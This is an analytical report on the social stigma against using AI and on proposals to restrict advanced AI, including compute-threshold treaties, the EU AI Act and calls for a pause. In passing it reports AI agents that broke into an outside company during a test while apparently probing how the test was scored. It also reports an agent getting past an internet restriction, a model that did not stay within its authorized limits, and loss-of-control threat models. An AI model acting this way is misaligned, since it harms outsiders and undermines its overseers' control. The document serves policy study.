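The penalty depended on the evaluator and the job. In a hiring experiment, 1,718 people chose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did, knowing that their own pay depended on how well the candidate performed. Participants who did not use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't either, while frequent users preferred daily users. In the last experiment, with 1,006 people, the penalty disappeared when the job was digital and suited to AI, such as sending personalized emails, and AI users seemed slightly better suited to it.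 All these evaluators were judging strangers, and Reif concedes that someone with a reputation for hard work might be penalized less.

Programmers face a similar judgement from their peers. In *Research*, a working paper on the hidden penalty of using AI at work, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had 1,026 engineers review identical code. The engineers rated the programmer's competence 9 per cent lower on average when they believed the programmer had used AI. In the vignette study *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people judged fictitious advertisements for family doctors. Doctors who said they used AI seemed less warm and less competent, and fewer people wanted an appointment with them. The penalty was stronger among younger participants, so unfamiliarity with new technology probably does not fully explain it.

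It is unclear who is penalized most for using AI. *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use* (2026) argues that people will judge AI use more harshly in groups they already stereotype as less able. Acar and colleagues found a larger penalty for women and older workers, but Reif and colleagues found no such difference, and the doctors' characteristics made little difference.

The type of task matters more consistently. Claessens, Veitch and Everett found that people judged AI use harshly for personal messages but much less so for writing code or organizing schedules, according to the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*. Everett said people think you care less if you use AI for social tasks. The milder judgment of AI-written code seems to conflict with the result for programmers, but engineers reviewing a colleague's code were judging the colleague's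 skill. A plausible explanation for both results is that AI use lowers people's standing when others treat the work as a sign of ability or affection. In experiments with real gig workers, people also paid less to those who had used AI because they thought those workers deserved less credit.

### Trust after disclosure

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona measured trust in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16 per cent when they learned that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less. Gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work, did not prevent the loss of trust.

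Even people who often used AI themselves trusted others less for using it. Schilke and Reimann found that favourable attitudes to technology reduced this loss of trust but did not eliminate it. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it. But disclosure still lowers trust, so a worker who expects nobody to find out has a reason to stay silent.

In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, the same researchers traced the loss of trust to three impressions: that using AI was unusual, that it suggested less commitment to the job, and that it made the work less authentically the person's own. AI use will seem less unusual as it spreads, but that won't necessarily change the other two impressions. The researchers say nobody yet knows whether the loss of trust will fade, according to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using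 AI at work makes people trust you less*.

### Dislike of the label and dislike of the work

A reader may reject an AI story because it is bad or because AI wrote it. Researchers can separate these reasons by showing everyone the same text and changing only who they say wrote it. *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, from Michigan Ross, describes 16 experiments in which Justin Berg, Manav Raj and Rob Seamans did this with pieces by ChatGPT between March 2023 and June 2024. Readers judged a piece less favorably when told that AI wrote it. This penalty persisted when they were told that a person had written it with AI as a tool, and when they were asked to judge quality and coherence instead of artistry. The team's early results were less clear, and *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023) found no meaningful effect on short stories.

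Other studies have used similar designs. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, compared passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with versions by the AI model GPT-4, sometimes swapping the labels. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave people one of two AI-written stories of about 200 words and credited it to a human, an AI or nobody. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested arguments about public policy.

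| What people judged | Participants | Effect of an AI label | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 27,000 | Ratings 6.2 per cent lower on average | Michigan Ross |
| Literary passages | 556 | A bias of 13.7 percentage points towards supposedly human work | Haverals |
| Very short stories | 254 | No reliable effect | Todasco and Cesare |
| Policy arguments | 1,601 | No significant effect on attitudes, judged accuracy or willingness to share | *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* |

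Readers rated very short stories about 4 per cent lower when the label named an AI as the author (an average of 4.52 out of 7, against 4.72 for a human). The sample was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably, so the result is weak evidence that such stories are an exception to the stigma. The label did change how long readers thought the story had taken to write, from 148 minutes for a human to 6 for an AI. Readers who thought the author had spent longer also enjoyed the story more, even among those told the author was an AI.

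The policy result fits the idea that the label matters less when people want information than when they value the author's effort. But readers can accept an argument and still think less of the person who had a machine write it, and the experiment did not measure whether they did.

People who dislike AI art often like AI pictures when they are unlabelled. In a test on the blog Astral Codex Ten, 11,123 people looked at 50 pictures, 26 of them made by AI, and tried to tell which were human work. The median participant got 60 per cent right. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers and found that 47 per cent of the people most hostile to AI art chose an AI picture as their favourite, slightly below the 52 per cent expected from random choice. Among the people most favourable to AI art, 60 per cent did.

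People were also 22 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite. They may have liked it more because they thought a person made it, or thought a person made it because it was so good, but the data can't show which. The AI pictures came from people who make AI art, so they were probably better than what most people see online.

In a field test on Google's advertising network, advertisements made entirely by AI drew up to 19 per cent more clicks than those by human experts. When a label disclosed the use of AI, the click rate was about 31.5 per cent lower than for unlabelled human advertisements, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. *AI Disguise*, a study of more than 16 billion advertisement views, found that AI images outperformed human ones only if they did not look like AI. Intense colours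 were one feature that made images look like AI, but viewers might have disliked those colours in any advertisement. The study therefore separates reactions to the image from reactions to the use of AI less clearly than the field test does.

### How creative communities enforce the rule

On 18 December 2025 the Indie Game Awards named *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* its Game of the Year. Within days the organizers withdrew that prize and another because the studio, Sandfall Interactive, had used generative AI. According to Arora (2025), the studio said it had briefly tried AI in 2022 to make temporary textures and removed them soon after the game's release. The organizers acknowledged the game's strong reputation but said the rule against generative AI applied to every entry. PC Gamer's *Indie Game Awards pulls two awards from Clair Obscur* reports that Sandfall had also told the organizers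 it used no generative AI, so the studio lost the prizes partly for a false declaration.

Nineteen jurors of the Independent Games Festival took a stricter position in November 2026, announcing that they would not vote for any game that used generative AI "in any capacity", including for code. The dispute was partly about *Big Walk*, whose developer, House House, had asked chatbots for help with bugs. VGC's *Big Walk studio says it used AI 'sparingly'* (2026) reports that the studio estimated well under 0.1 per cent of the code had anything to do with AI. Playtech's *Jocul Big Walk, în mijlocul unei controverse legate de AI* (2026) reports that the help came to about ten lines in the example the studio gave.

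House House apologized, called its lack of an AI policy a failure, and worried that even admitting AI use might make the technology seem normal. It did not cite the quality of its game in its defense. The studio therefore accepted the standard it had failed to meet, as stigma requires. The jurors treated a tiny breach as a full violation, as people do under the nuclear taboo. But they spoke only for themselves, after what they called intense disagreement among the festival's judges.

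In December 2025 the writers' association behind the Nebula Awards, a major prize for science fiction and fantasy, said that authors who had used AI for part of a work could enter if they disclosed it. After protests the board apologized and within days, according to Qazinform's *Nebula Awards tighten rules after AI controversy*, excluded all work written even partly with generative AI, so disclosing such use now disqualifies an entry.

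Consumers punish companies through reviews and complaints. In May 2026 the studio behind the game *Party Animals* announced a $75,000 contest for videos made mainly with AI. Within a day, players posted more than 800 negative reviews on Steam, the largest shop for computer games. Tech Times' *Party Animals Studio Recreate Games Loses Steam "Very Positive" Rating* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of 1,200 recent reviews were negative. The studio apologized and asked players whether to cancel the contest, drop AI from it, or add a category for work made without AI. In December 2025 McDonald's withdrew an AI-made Christmas advertisement in the Netherlands after viewers objected. Such pressure does not always work. Coca-Cola met similar criticism in 2024 but made another AI Christmas advertisement the next year.

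Shops and unions have chosen milder rules. Steam requires developers to disclose AI-made content but, as House House pointed out, not help with code. Like labels on genetically modified food, these notices let buyers refuse a product because of how it was made. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract bars Hollywood studios from making writers use AI and from crediting AI as a writer, but writers may use it if the studio agrees. The contract protects pay and credit without treating writers who use AI as disgraced.

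These penalties fall mainly on the people and studios that use AI, not on the companies that develop it. With genetically modified food, they fell mainly on the developers. Campaigners who want to stigmatize AI developers cannot assume that the existing hostility will extend to those companies.

### Concealed use and false accusations

Enforcement depends on knowing who used AI. In November 2026, James Earl O'Brien cancelled the Atari Homebrew Awards, for new games written for old Atari machines, because he had no reliable way to find out. He had found that most developers had used AI at some level. Some refused to say whether they had, "even after several pointed questions", according to Tom's Hardware's *Flood of AI-coded games cancels this year's Atari Homebrew Awards*. O'Brien considered detection software unreliable and feared that letting the public decide would lead to witch hunts.

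Readers accuse authors of using AI even when the bookseller has not labeled a book as AI-generated. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon reviews in which customers voice such suspicions. In 2026 the organizers of the Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary award, removed a novel by Thélyson Orélien from their longlist amid similar allegations, according to The Indian Express' *When AI vies for literary glory* (2026). An allegation can damage a writer even if nobody proves it. Students have sued colleges that failed or expelled them on suspicion of using AI, according to the University of Michigan's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages*.

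Chen and colleagues found a link between liking a work and believing a person made it. If people treat quality as a sign of human authorship, a clumsy human writer may attract more suspicion than someone who secretly uses a good AI model. People can also be penalized for AI use they had no part in. The organizers of New Zealand's main fiction prize excluded two novels because their covers included AI-generated images, although nobody had objected to the writing.

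### People who use AI and disapprove of it

People can use AI privately and condemn it in others, so widespread use does not show that the stigma is weak. In a June 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 50 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 73 per cent were willing to let it help them at least a little with everyday activities. At least 23 per cent must have been in both groups. However, concern is milder than disapproval, and people who are willing to use AI may not actually use it.

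Frequent AI users who trusted others less for using AI are better evidence of stigma, as is House House, which used chatbots while supporting people who oppose them. Among game developers, hostility has grown as the tools have spread. In the Game Developers Conference's survey published in January 2026, 52 per cent said generative AI was harming their industry, up from 18 per cent two years earlier. Thirty-six per cent used it at work, though they may not be the same people who said it was harmful.

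The stigma seems to affect what people admit more than what they do. Someone who drafts a difficult email with AI benefits at once and loses standing only if the recipient finds out. Prizes and reviews can change behaviour more, because a studio or author has a public reputation to protect and a competitor may expose them. Even so, *Clair Obscur* kept the nine prizes it had won at the larger Game Awards earlier that month.

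### Which objections would fade

People who oppose generative AI usually give several reasons. The festival jurors cited its effects on the economy, jobs, the environment and the spread of information, and said developers had trained AI on programmers' past work without consent. Some of these complaints, but not all, would remain even if companies behaved well.

Objections about consent and copyright are the easiest to address, because developers could license their training material. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, sued OpenAI in 2023 for training on its members' books without permission, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies of their books. An artist who objected only to unpaid copying could accept a model trained entirely on licensed work. Many artists would still object, because they could lose commissions to a licensed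 model just as easily.

Fear of losing work will probably grow as the models improve, even though better models weaken complaints that AI pictures are ugly or that AI code is full of mistakes. Contracts like the Writers Guild's can protect union members, but not a freelance illustrator whose clients stop hiring them.

Objections about effort and authenticity are harder to predict. Some of the penalty might disappear if people believed that an artist had spent weeks directing an AI, since readers in the short-story experiment valued apparent effort even from an AI. But a condolence letter is supposed to show that the writer made an effort, and better software can't supply the writer's effort.

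Complaints about energy use could fade for ordinary text generation. Google estimated in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as nine seconds of television. This is the company's own figure, and it excludes the energy used to train the model. Generating video takes far more energy, and total consumption can rise even if each request uses less.

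Earlier artistic technologies went through similar disputes. The poet Charles Baudelaire called photography a refuge for failed painters in 1859, and in 1982 a London branch of the British Musicians' Union voted to ban synthesizers. Both technologies became respectable as audiences learned to recognize the skill in using them, and photographers gained exhibitions and prizes of their own. Some people are trying the same approach with AI. France now has a prize for books co-written with it, and the Atari fan site AtariAge has opened a separate forum for AI-assisted games. The comparison is limited because AI image generators, unlike cameras, were built by copying millions of existing images, and a person needs far less skill to get a finished picture from AI than an early photographer did to make one.

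### Opposition to data centres

Residents who block a data centre, a building full of computers that run AI, obstruct everything it would be used for, which may include both a hospital's work and a website full of fake pictures. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks this opposition, counted $64 billion worth of American projects that developers had abandoned or delayed amid local resistance in the two years to early 2025. Residents complain about noise, water use, lost farmland and higher electricity bills, and many would object to a noisy factory on the same site. A company can reduce these local problems by moving the project, making it quieter or paying for the power lines. A resident may oppose the building and think no worse of a neighbour who uses a chatbot or works for an AI company. Stigma would be evident if people still rejected a data centre that did them no harm, or looked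 down on those who built or worked in it. Some opponents do object to AI itself, but it is impossible to tell how many from votes against building permits.

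## Whether limits on use reach the main risks of advanced AI

The EU can fine an employer who uses AI to read workers' moods, because the employer chose to use it that way. But a thief can copy an AI system before anyone uses it in a forbidden way, and a system can do damage its developer never intended. People who want to prohibit superintelligence therefore argue that limits on use would miss the worst dangers of advanced AI. Their opponents reply that harm depends on how people deploy a system, and that limits on the system itself mainly burden harmless work.

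### Danger before deployment

A list of forbidden uses assumes that somebody decides how to use the system and cares about the rule or the penalty. That assumption can fail in several ways:

- The developer loses control. An AI system pursues a goal that nobody meant to give it and evades attempts to correct it or switch it off.
- Someone steals the system. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and whoever copies the file can run the model without the developer's safeguards.
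- Someone who ignores norms misuses it. Article 5 of the EU AI Act would not deter a terrorist who wanted help making a biological weapon.

The rule that defines chemical weapons by purpose works partly because a drum of chemicals does nothing until a person uses it. Even so, the stigma against gas did not stop the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo from releasing sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult needed trained chemists and its own plant, which few such groups could obtain. A capable AI model might supply some of the expertise that other groups lack.

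In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) conclude that governments have to act before anyone trains a dangerous system. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organization that has long warned of human extinction from AI. They argue that if merely running a model could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how companies train them, which would be more invasive.

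Harm can occur without a forbidden deployment, as it did in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests.

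OpenAI was testing the agents for dangerous skills, not deploying them to attack anyone. Safety advocates ask companies to run such tests, so a sensible list of forbidden uses would not include them. The existing law against breaking into computers did not help, because no person had decided to break in. However, the damage fell far short of a catastrophe, and better isolation might have prevented it. The incident supports rules on how companies test and contain their models, but it doesn't prove that governments must stop companies from building them.

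### The case for regulating use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect people to remain in control of AI as it spreads and think regulators are right to focus more on its use than on its development.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often lacks the context to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Someone who wants to trick a company's employees into revealing their passwords might ask a model to summarize their public profiles and then write them a friendly email. A marketing firm might make the same requests. The harm comes from how the attacker combines the answers, which happens outside the model. A model strict enough to stop the attacker would also refuse the marketing firm. They would therefore rely mainly on other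 defences, such as email filters, secure browsers and staff training. They would restrict access to dangerous materials and equipment to guard against biological weapons.

Restricting models could also leave defenders worse off. A model that can find a flaw in a program helps a hacker exploit it, but it also helps the program's owner repair it first. If companies train their models to refuse to look for flaws, the owner loses that help, while a determined attacker can train another model.

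This argument is more convincing about misuse than about loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic loss of control a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements settled the question. They also doubt that a system that followed instructions with dangerous literalness would be given important responsibilities, because it would first have to work reliably on less critical tasks, where a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would be sent back for repair.

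The July incident gives some support to both sides. OpenAI found the behaviour before giving those agents anything important to run, which is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to learn. But the test harmed an outsider. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on early failures being small, and a more capable system could do more damage in its first failed test.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also objected to regulating models when he vetoed the state bill SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safeguards against catastrophe. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. He wrote that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model and might miss smaller models that were just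 as dangerous.

The burden on basic functions was probably lighter than Newsom implied. A shop that used a large model to answer customers would have had no duties under the bill, which fell on the developer and on companies that supplied computing power for training. The developer might still have raised its prices or held back a model. Newsom agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that also covers models based on how much computation went into training them. It requires their developers to report serious safety incidents, and the larger companies must also publish their safety plans.

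Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), objecting that limits on what companies may release restrict the liberty of people who aren't causing the harm. Governments could enforce limits on nuclear weapons, at some cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but they see no equivalent for AI. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones, so restrictions gain little time unless governments keep tightening them. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help briefly, while schools, hospitals and power grids improve their defences.

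Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Whether that is enough depends on whether people would survive the first serious failure. Societies learned to live with computer viruses because people could write patches after each outbreak, but nobody could learn from a failure that caused human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of the measures they favour, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue those measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

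### Calls to prohibit a capability

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last at least until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably and the public strongly supports building it. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

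Under such a prohibition, a company could not defend itself by promising to use its superintelligence only for medicine. But the statement does not ask for a taboo, because the signatories say what evidence would change their minds.

A month earlier, more than 200 prominent people had signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. Its organizers suggested ruling out some uses, such as giving AI command of nuclear weapons and using it for mass surveillance. They also suggested ruling out some kinds of system, such as AI that can copy or improve itself without permission and AI that people cannot shut down at once if they lose control of it.

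Limits on how a system behaves cover some of what a list of banned uses leaves out, because a system could violate one during a test. They are also narrower than a ban on superintelligence, since a company could build a very capable model as long as the model stayed under control. But the company has to know how its model will behave. A model might behave well in every test and differently elsewhere, and evaluators have already caught leading models acting deceptively.

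### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty to show how a prohibition might work. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Their draft therefore limits computation, counted in floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps a chip performs.

The draft would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could add only limited further training. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the upper limit by mid-2025, so the draft would ban training runs that companies were then doing routinely.

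To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft requires every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so nobody could quickly train a forbidden model on unmonitored chips.

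Limiting computation would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to do more with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over two years, and ordinary home computers might eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. Their draft therefore restricts research that would make general models more capable. They call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no way to avoid them.

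Under the draft, the body that runs the agreement could exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other work it considers safe, even if it exceeds the training limit. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says most people would not notice such a ban. Chatbots would still work but improve less often.

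That description is fair for someone who only uses chatbots, but for researchers and AI companies the ban would cover most attempts to build a better general model, whatever its purpose. Under the draft's definitions, anyone who breaks the training limits without authorization is also presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. This means inspectors would not have to prove intent, which is difficult under the ban on blinding lasers. But it would also treat a company training a better translation model as if it were trying to build something that could destroy humanity.

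Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would sacrifice useful AI, impose costs on industry, risk exposing secrets and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They also say no government yet has the political will to adopt it.

### Computing clusters as a target

Regulating AI before deployment requires something to inspect, but software is easy to hide. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) compares data, algorithms and computing power, the three main ingredients of a large model. Civilian and military developers need all three, but Hickey considers computing power the most promising basis for telling their work apart.

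A large computing cluster is easy to find because it contains thousands of specialized chips, uses a great deal of electricity and needs heavy cooling. This is an important exception to the claim that AI has no physical bottleneck. It also weakens the conclusion of a preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), that AI is harder to control than nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on every factor that helped governments control those weapons. One reason the paper gives is low barriers to entry, but few organizations can afford the chips to train a leading model.

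Finding a computing cluster does not show what it is used for. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that the same machines may serve researchers, paying customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, an inspector might need to see how the chips are connected and how busy they are. Those records could also show how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power and how a company organizes its most valuable work. High integration and low distinguishability make other dual-use technologies hard to inspect in the same way.

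Daley compares the difficulty to the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year. The Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed left out underground tests. For AI, he suggests using monitoring equipment that reports whether a run obeyed the rules and reveals as little else as possible, though nobody has shown that this would work against a determined state.

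If inspectors discover a forbidden training run after the developer has trained and copied the model, they are too late to prevent anything. Some newer models also gain ability by computing for longer when they answer a question, which a limit on training does not cover. Daley therefore defends training computation as a useful warning sign for now but not as a permanent measure of danger.

Computing clusters could also become a target for stigma, because people can see and photograph them. But a passer-by can't tell whether a cluster is being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, so disgust at clusters used for training would probably spread to the rest.

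### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

The EU has taken a middle course between regulating uses and prohibiting a capability. The AI Act bans only particular practices, but since August 2025 it has also required companies that develop general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training material.

Companies whose models may pose "systemic risk" must also test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. A voluntary code of practice that explains these duties lists loss of control among the risks, alongside cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. The American laws and the MIRI draft also use training computation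 as a threshold, each with its own limit.

| Rule | Operations used in training | What happens above that amount |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, lower limit | 10²² | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run |
| MIRI draft, upper limit | 10²⁴ | Nobody may train the model without an exemption |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The developer must test for and reduce systemic risks |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The developer must report serious incidents, and large companies must publish safety plans |

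The European Commission can also extend the duties to a model below the threshold if it is unusually capable, which partly addresses Newsom's worry about small but dangerous models. The duties apply to the developer regardless of how customers use the model, but they don't limit how powerful a model companies can build.

The Act covers models that companies put on the European market. Its main gap is that it largely leaves out research and testing before then, so a company could have an accident like the one in July with a model that the duties did not yet cover.

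### Whether building superintelligence could become shameful

A prohibition would be easier to enforce if engineers were ashamed to break it. Superintelligence has some but not all of the features that left earlier technologies open to stigma.

| Feature | Superintelligence |
|---|---|
| A nameable category | Yes. One word is enough, and many people know it. |
| A vivid harm | Partly. Films have made the danger easy to picture, but there are no victims to photograph. |
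| A clear line | No. Experts disagree about what would count, and outsiders might not see a company cross the line. |
| Replaceable usefulness | Partly. Nobody depends on it yet, but its supporters expect benefits that nothing else could provide. |
| An older prohibition | Hardly. Stories such as *Frankenstein* warn against making a creature one can't control, but no existing rule forbids it. |

Campaigners against superintelligence have an advantage because nobody uses it yet. Governments similarly banned blinding lasers before armies came to rely on them. But companies get closer to superintelligence by improving products that people already use. *Can a technology really be stopped?* accepts that nuclear power frightens people because they associate it with the bomb, while they associate AI with harmless tools such as ChatGPT. The good reputation of chatbots may therefore make more dangerous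 systems harder to stigmatize.

Leading the field of AI currently brings prestige. Meta called its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs, and another American company is called Safe Superintelligence. Companies would not choose such names if customers, investors and recruits found superintelligence disgraceful. By contrast, when Iraq used poison gas in the 1980s, its government denied it.

AI developers would feel ashamed only if they shared the campaigners' standard. They already agree that human extinction would be terrible, and some of their leaders have warned of it. But they dispute that their own work makes it likely, or they say someone else would build the system anyway. Scher and colleagues cite Elon Musk as an example of the second view. This argument is an excuse, and people make excuses for conduct they expect others to question. If campaigners persuaded the public that the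 danger was real, developers could hardly deny sharing the campaigners' standard.

### Miller's case for a moral backlash

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2023 that public disgust could slow AI more than regulation would. He expected the backlash to grow from harms people could already see, including lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and violence. He thought that if the public came to regard AI research as evil, researchers would leave for other well-paid work, investors would avoid the industry, and chip makers, banks and other suppliers would refuse to work with it. Laws would then be easier to pass, and easier to enforce because ordinary people would report violations. Miller pointed out that bans on chemical weapons and human cloning followed moral condemnation.

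Miller's argument about researchers is plausible, because they are used to admiration and many could find other work in computing. A few businesses can also shut a technology out of a market once they fear for their reputations, as happened with GM food. But the hostility to generative AI has so far fallen mainly on its users, not its developers. Miller also expected large companies to get rid of an AI unit that tainted them, which is less likely now that AI is central to the plans of Microsoft and Google.

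Disgust might also drive out the wrong people, since the researchers most sensitive to moral criticism would probably leave first, and those who stayed would care less about it. Miller notes that scientists in controversial fields tend to be people who can tolerate hostility. A backlash in the United States alone would not affect Chinese laboratories. Miller insists that the movement should be peaceful, but he imagines landlords, schools and families shunning researchers, which would punish those working on safety as harshly as those who ignore it.

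### Maas's cases of restraint

Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, has collected cases in which governments or companies delayed or gave up a promising technology. Edward Teller, the American physicist, planned a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Governments considered or started 30 to 40 nuclear weapons programmes, and most ended without a bomb. The United States also gave up nuclear-powered aircraft and its attempts to control the weather as a weapon of war.

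Maas argues that people underestimate how often powerful technologies are turned down, because weapons that were never built are easier to forget than those that armies used. People may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. Maas's collection of cases weakens the claim that this never happens.

Maas offers limited evidence about stigma. He finds that governments gave up some projects because of cost, political infighting or diplomatic bargaining, and only a few out of moral concern or public pressure. One of his civilian examples does involve a technology's image. Electric cars once sold about as well as petrol cars in the United States, and he attributes their decline partly to buyers who thought petrol engines more masculine. Petrol cars could also travel further, which probably contributed to the decline.

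Maas doesn't claim that restraint on AI would be easy. Many of the abandoned projects needed years of spending before they could produce anything useful, and a single institution often controlled them. Advanced AI has several competing developers, and each improvement gives them something to sell, whereas Teller's bomb would have earned nothing before it was finished.

### The pauses, the letter and the accord of 2026

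After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until late August. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training got past a restriction on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models that involved tools. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in tests. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

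These pauses look like prudence rather than stigma. OpenAI tied them to particular failures and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. Better safeguards would not end a stigma, just as making gas shells safer would not make gas weapons acceptable. Concern about lawsuits, regulators and customers may also have contributed to the pauses.

Employees of AI companies called for restraint in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating the speed of development, first across the industry and then between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Pacing the work means continuing it at a controlled speed, so employees and executives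 who ask for this are not calling the work disgraceful.

The appeals may still help create a norm against recklessness. When the leaders of a field say that moving too fast is irresponsible, critics can judge a company that races ahead by the industry's own standard. There was a hint of this in September, when Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown but said that his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. If a stigma develops, it may attach only to careless developers.

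On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding and also vowed never to "stifle" AI.

The accord is not evidence of stigma, since signing it with the president honours the companies. It is only weak evidence of prudence, because a company can sign without changing much. Its force depends mainly on reputation. A company could lose standing for breaking its promises, even if nobody thought less of it for trying to build superintelligence.
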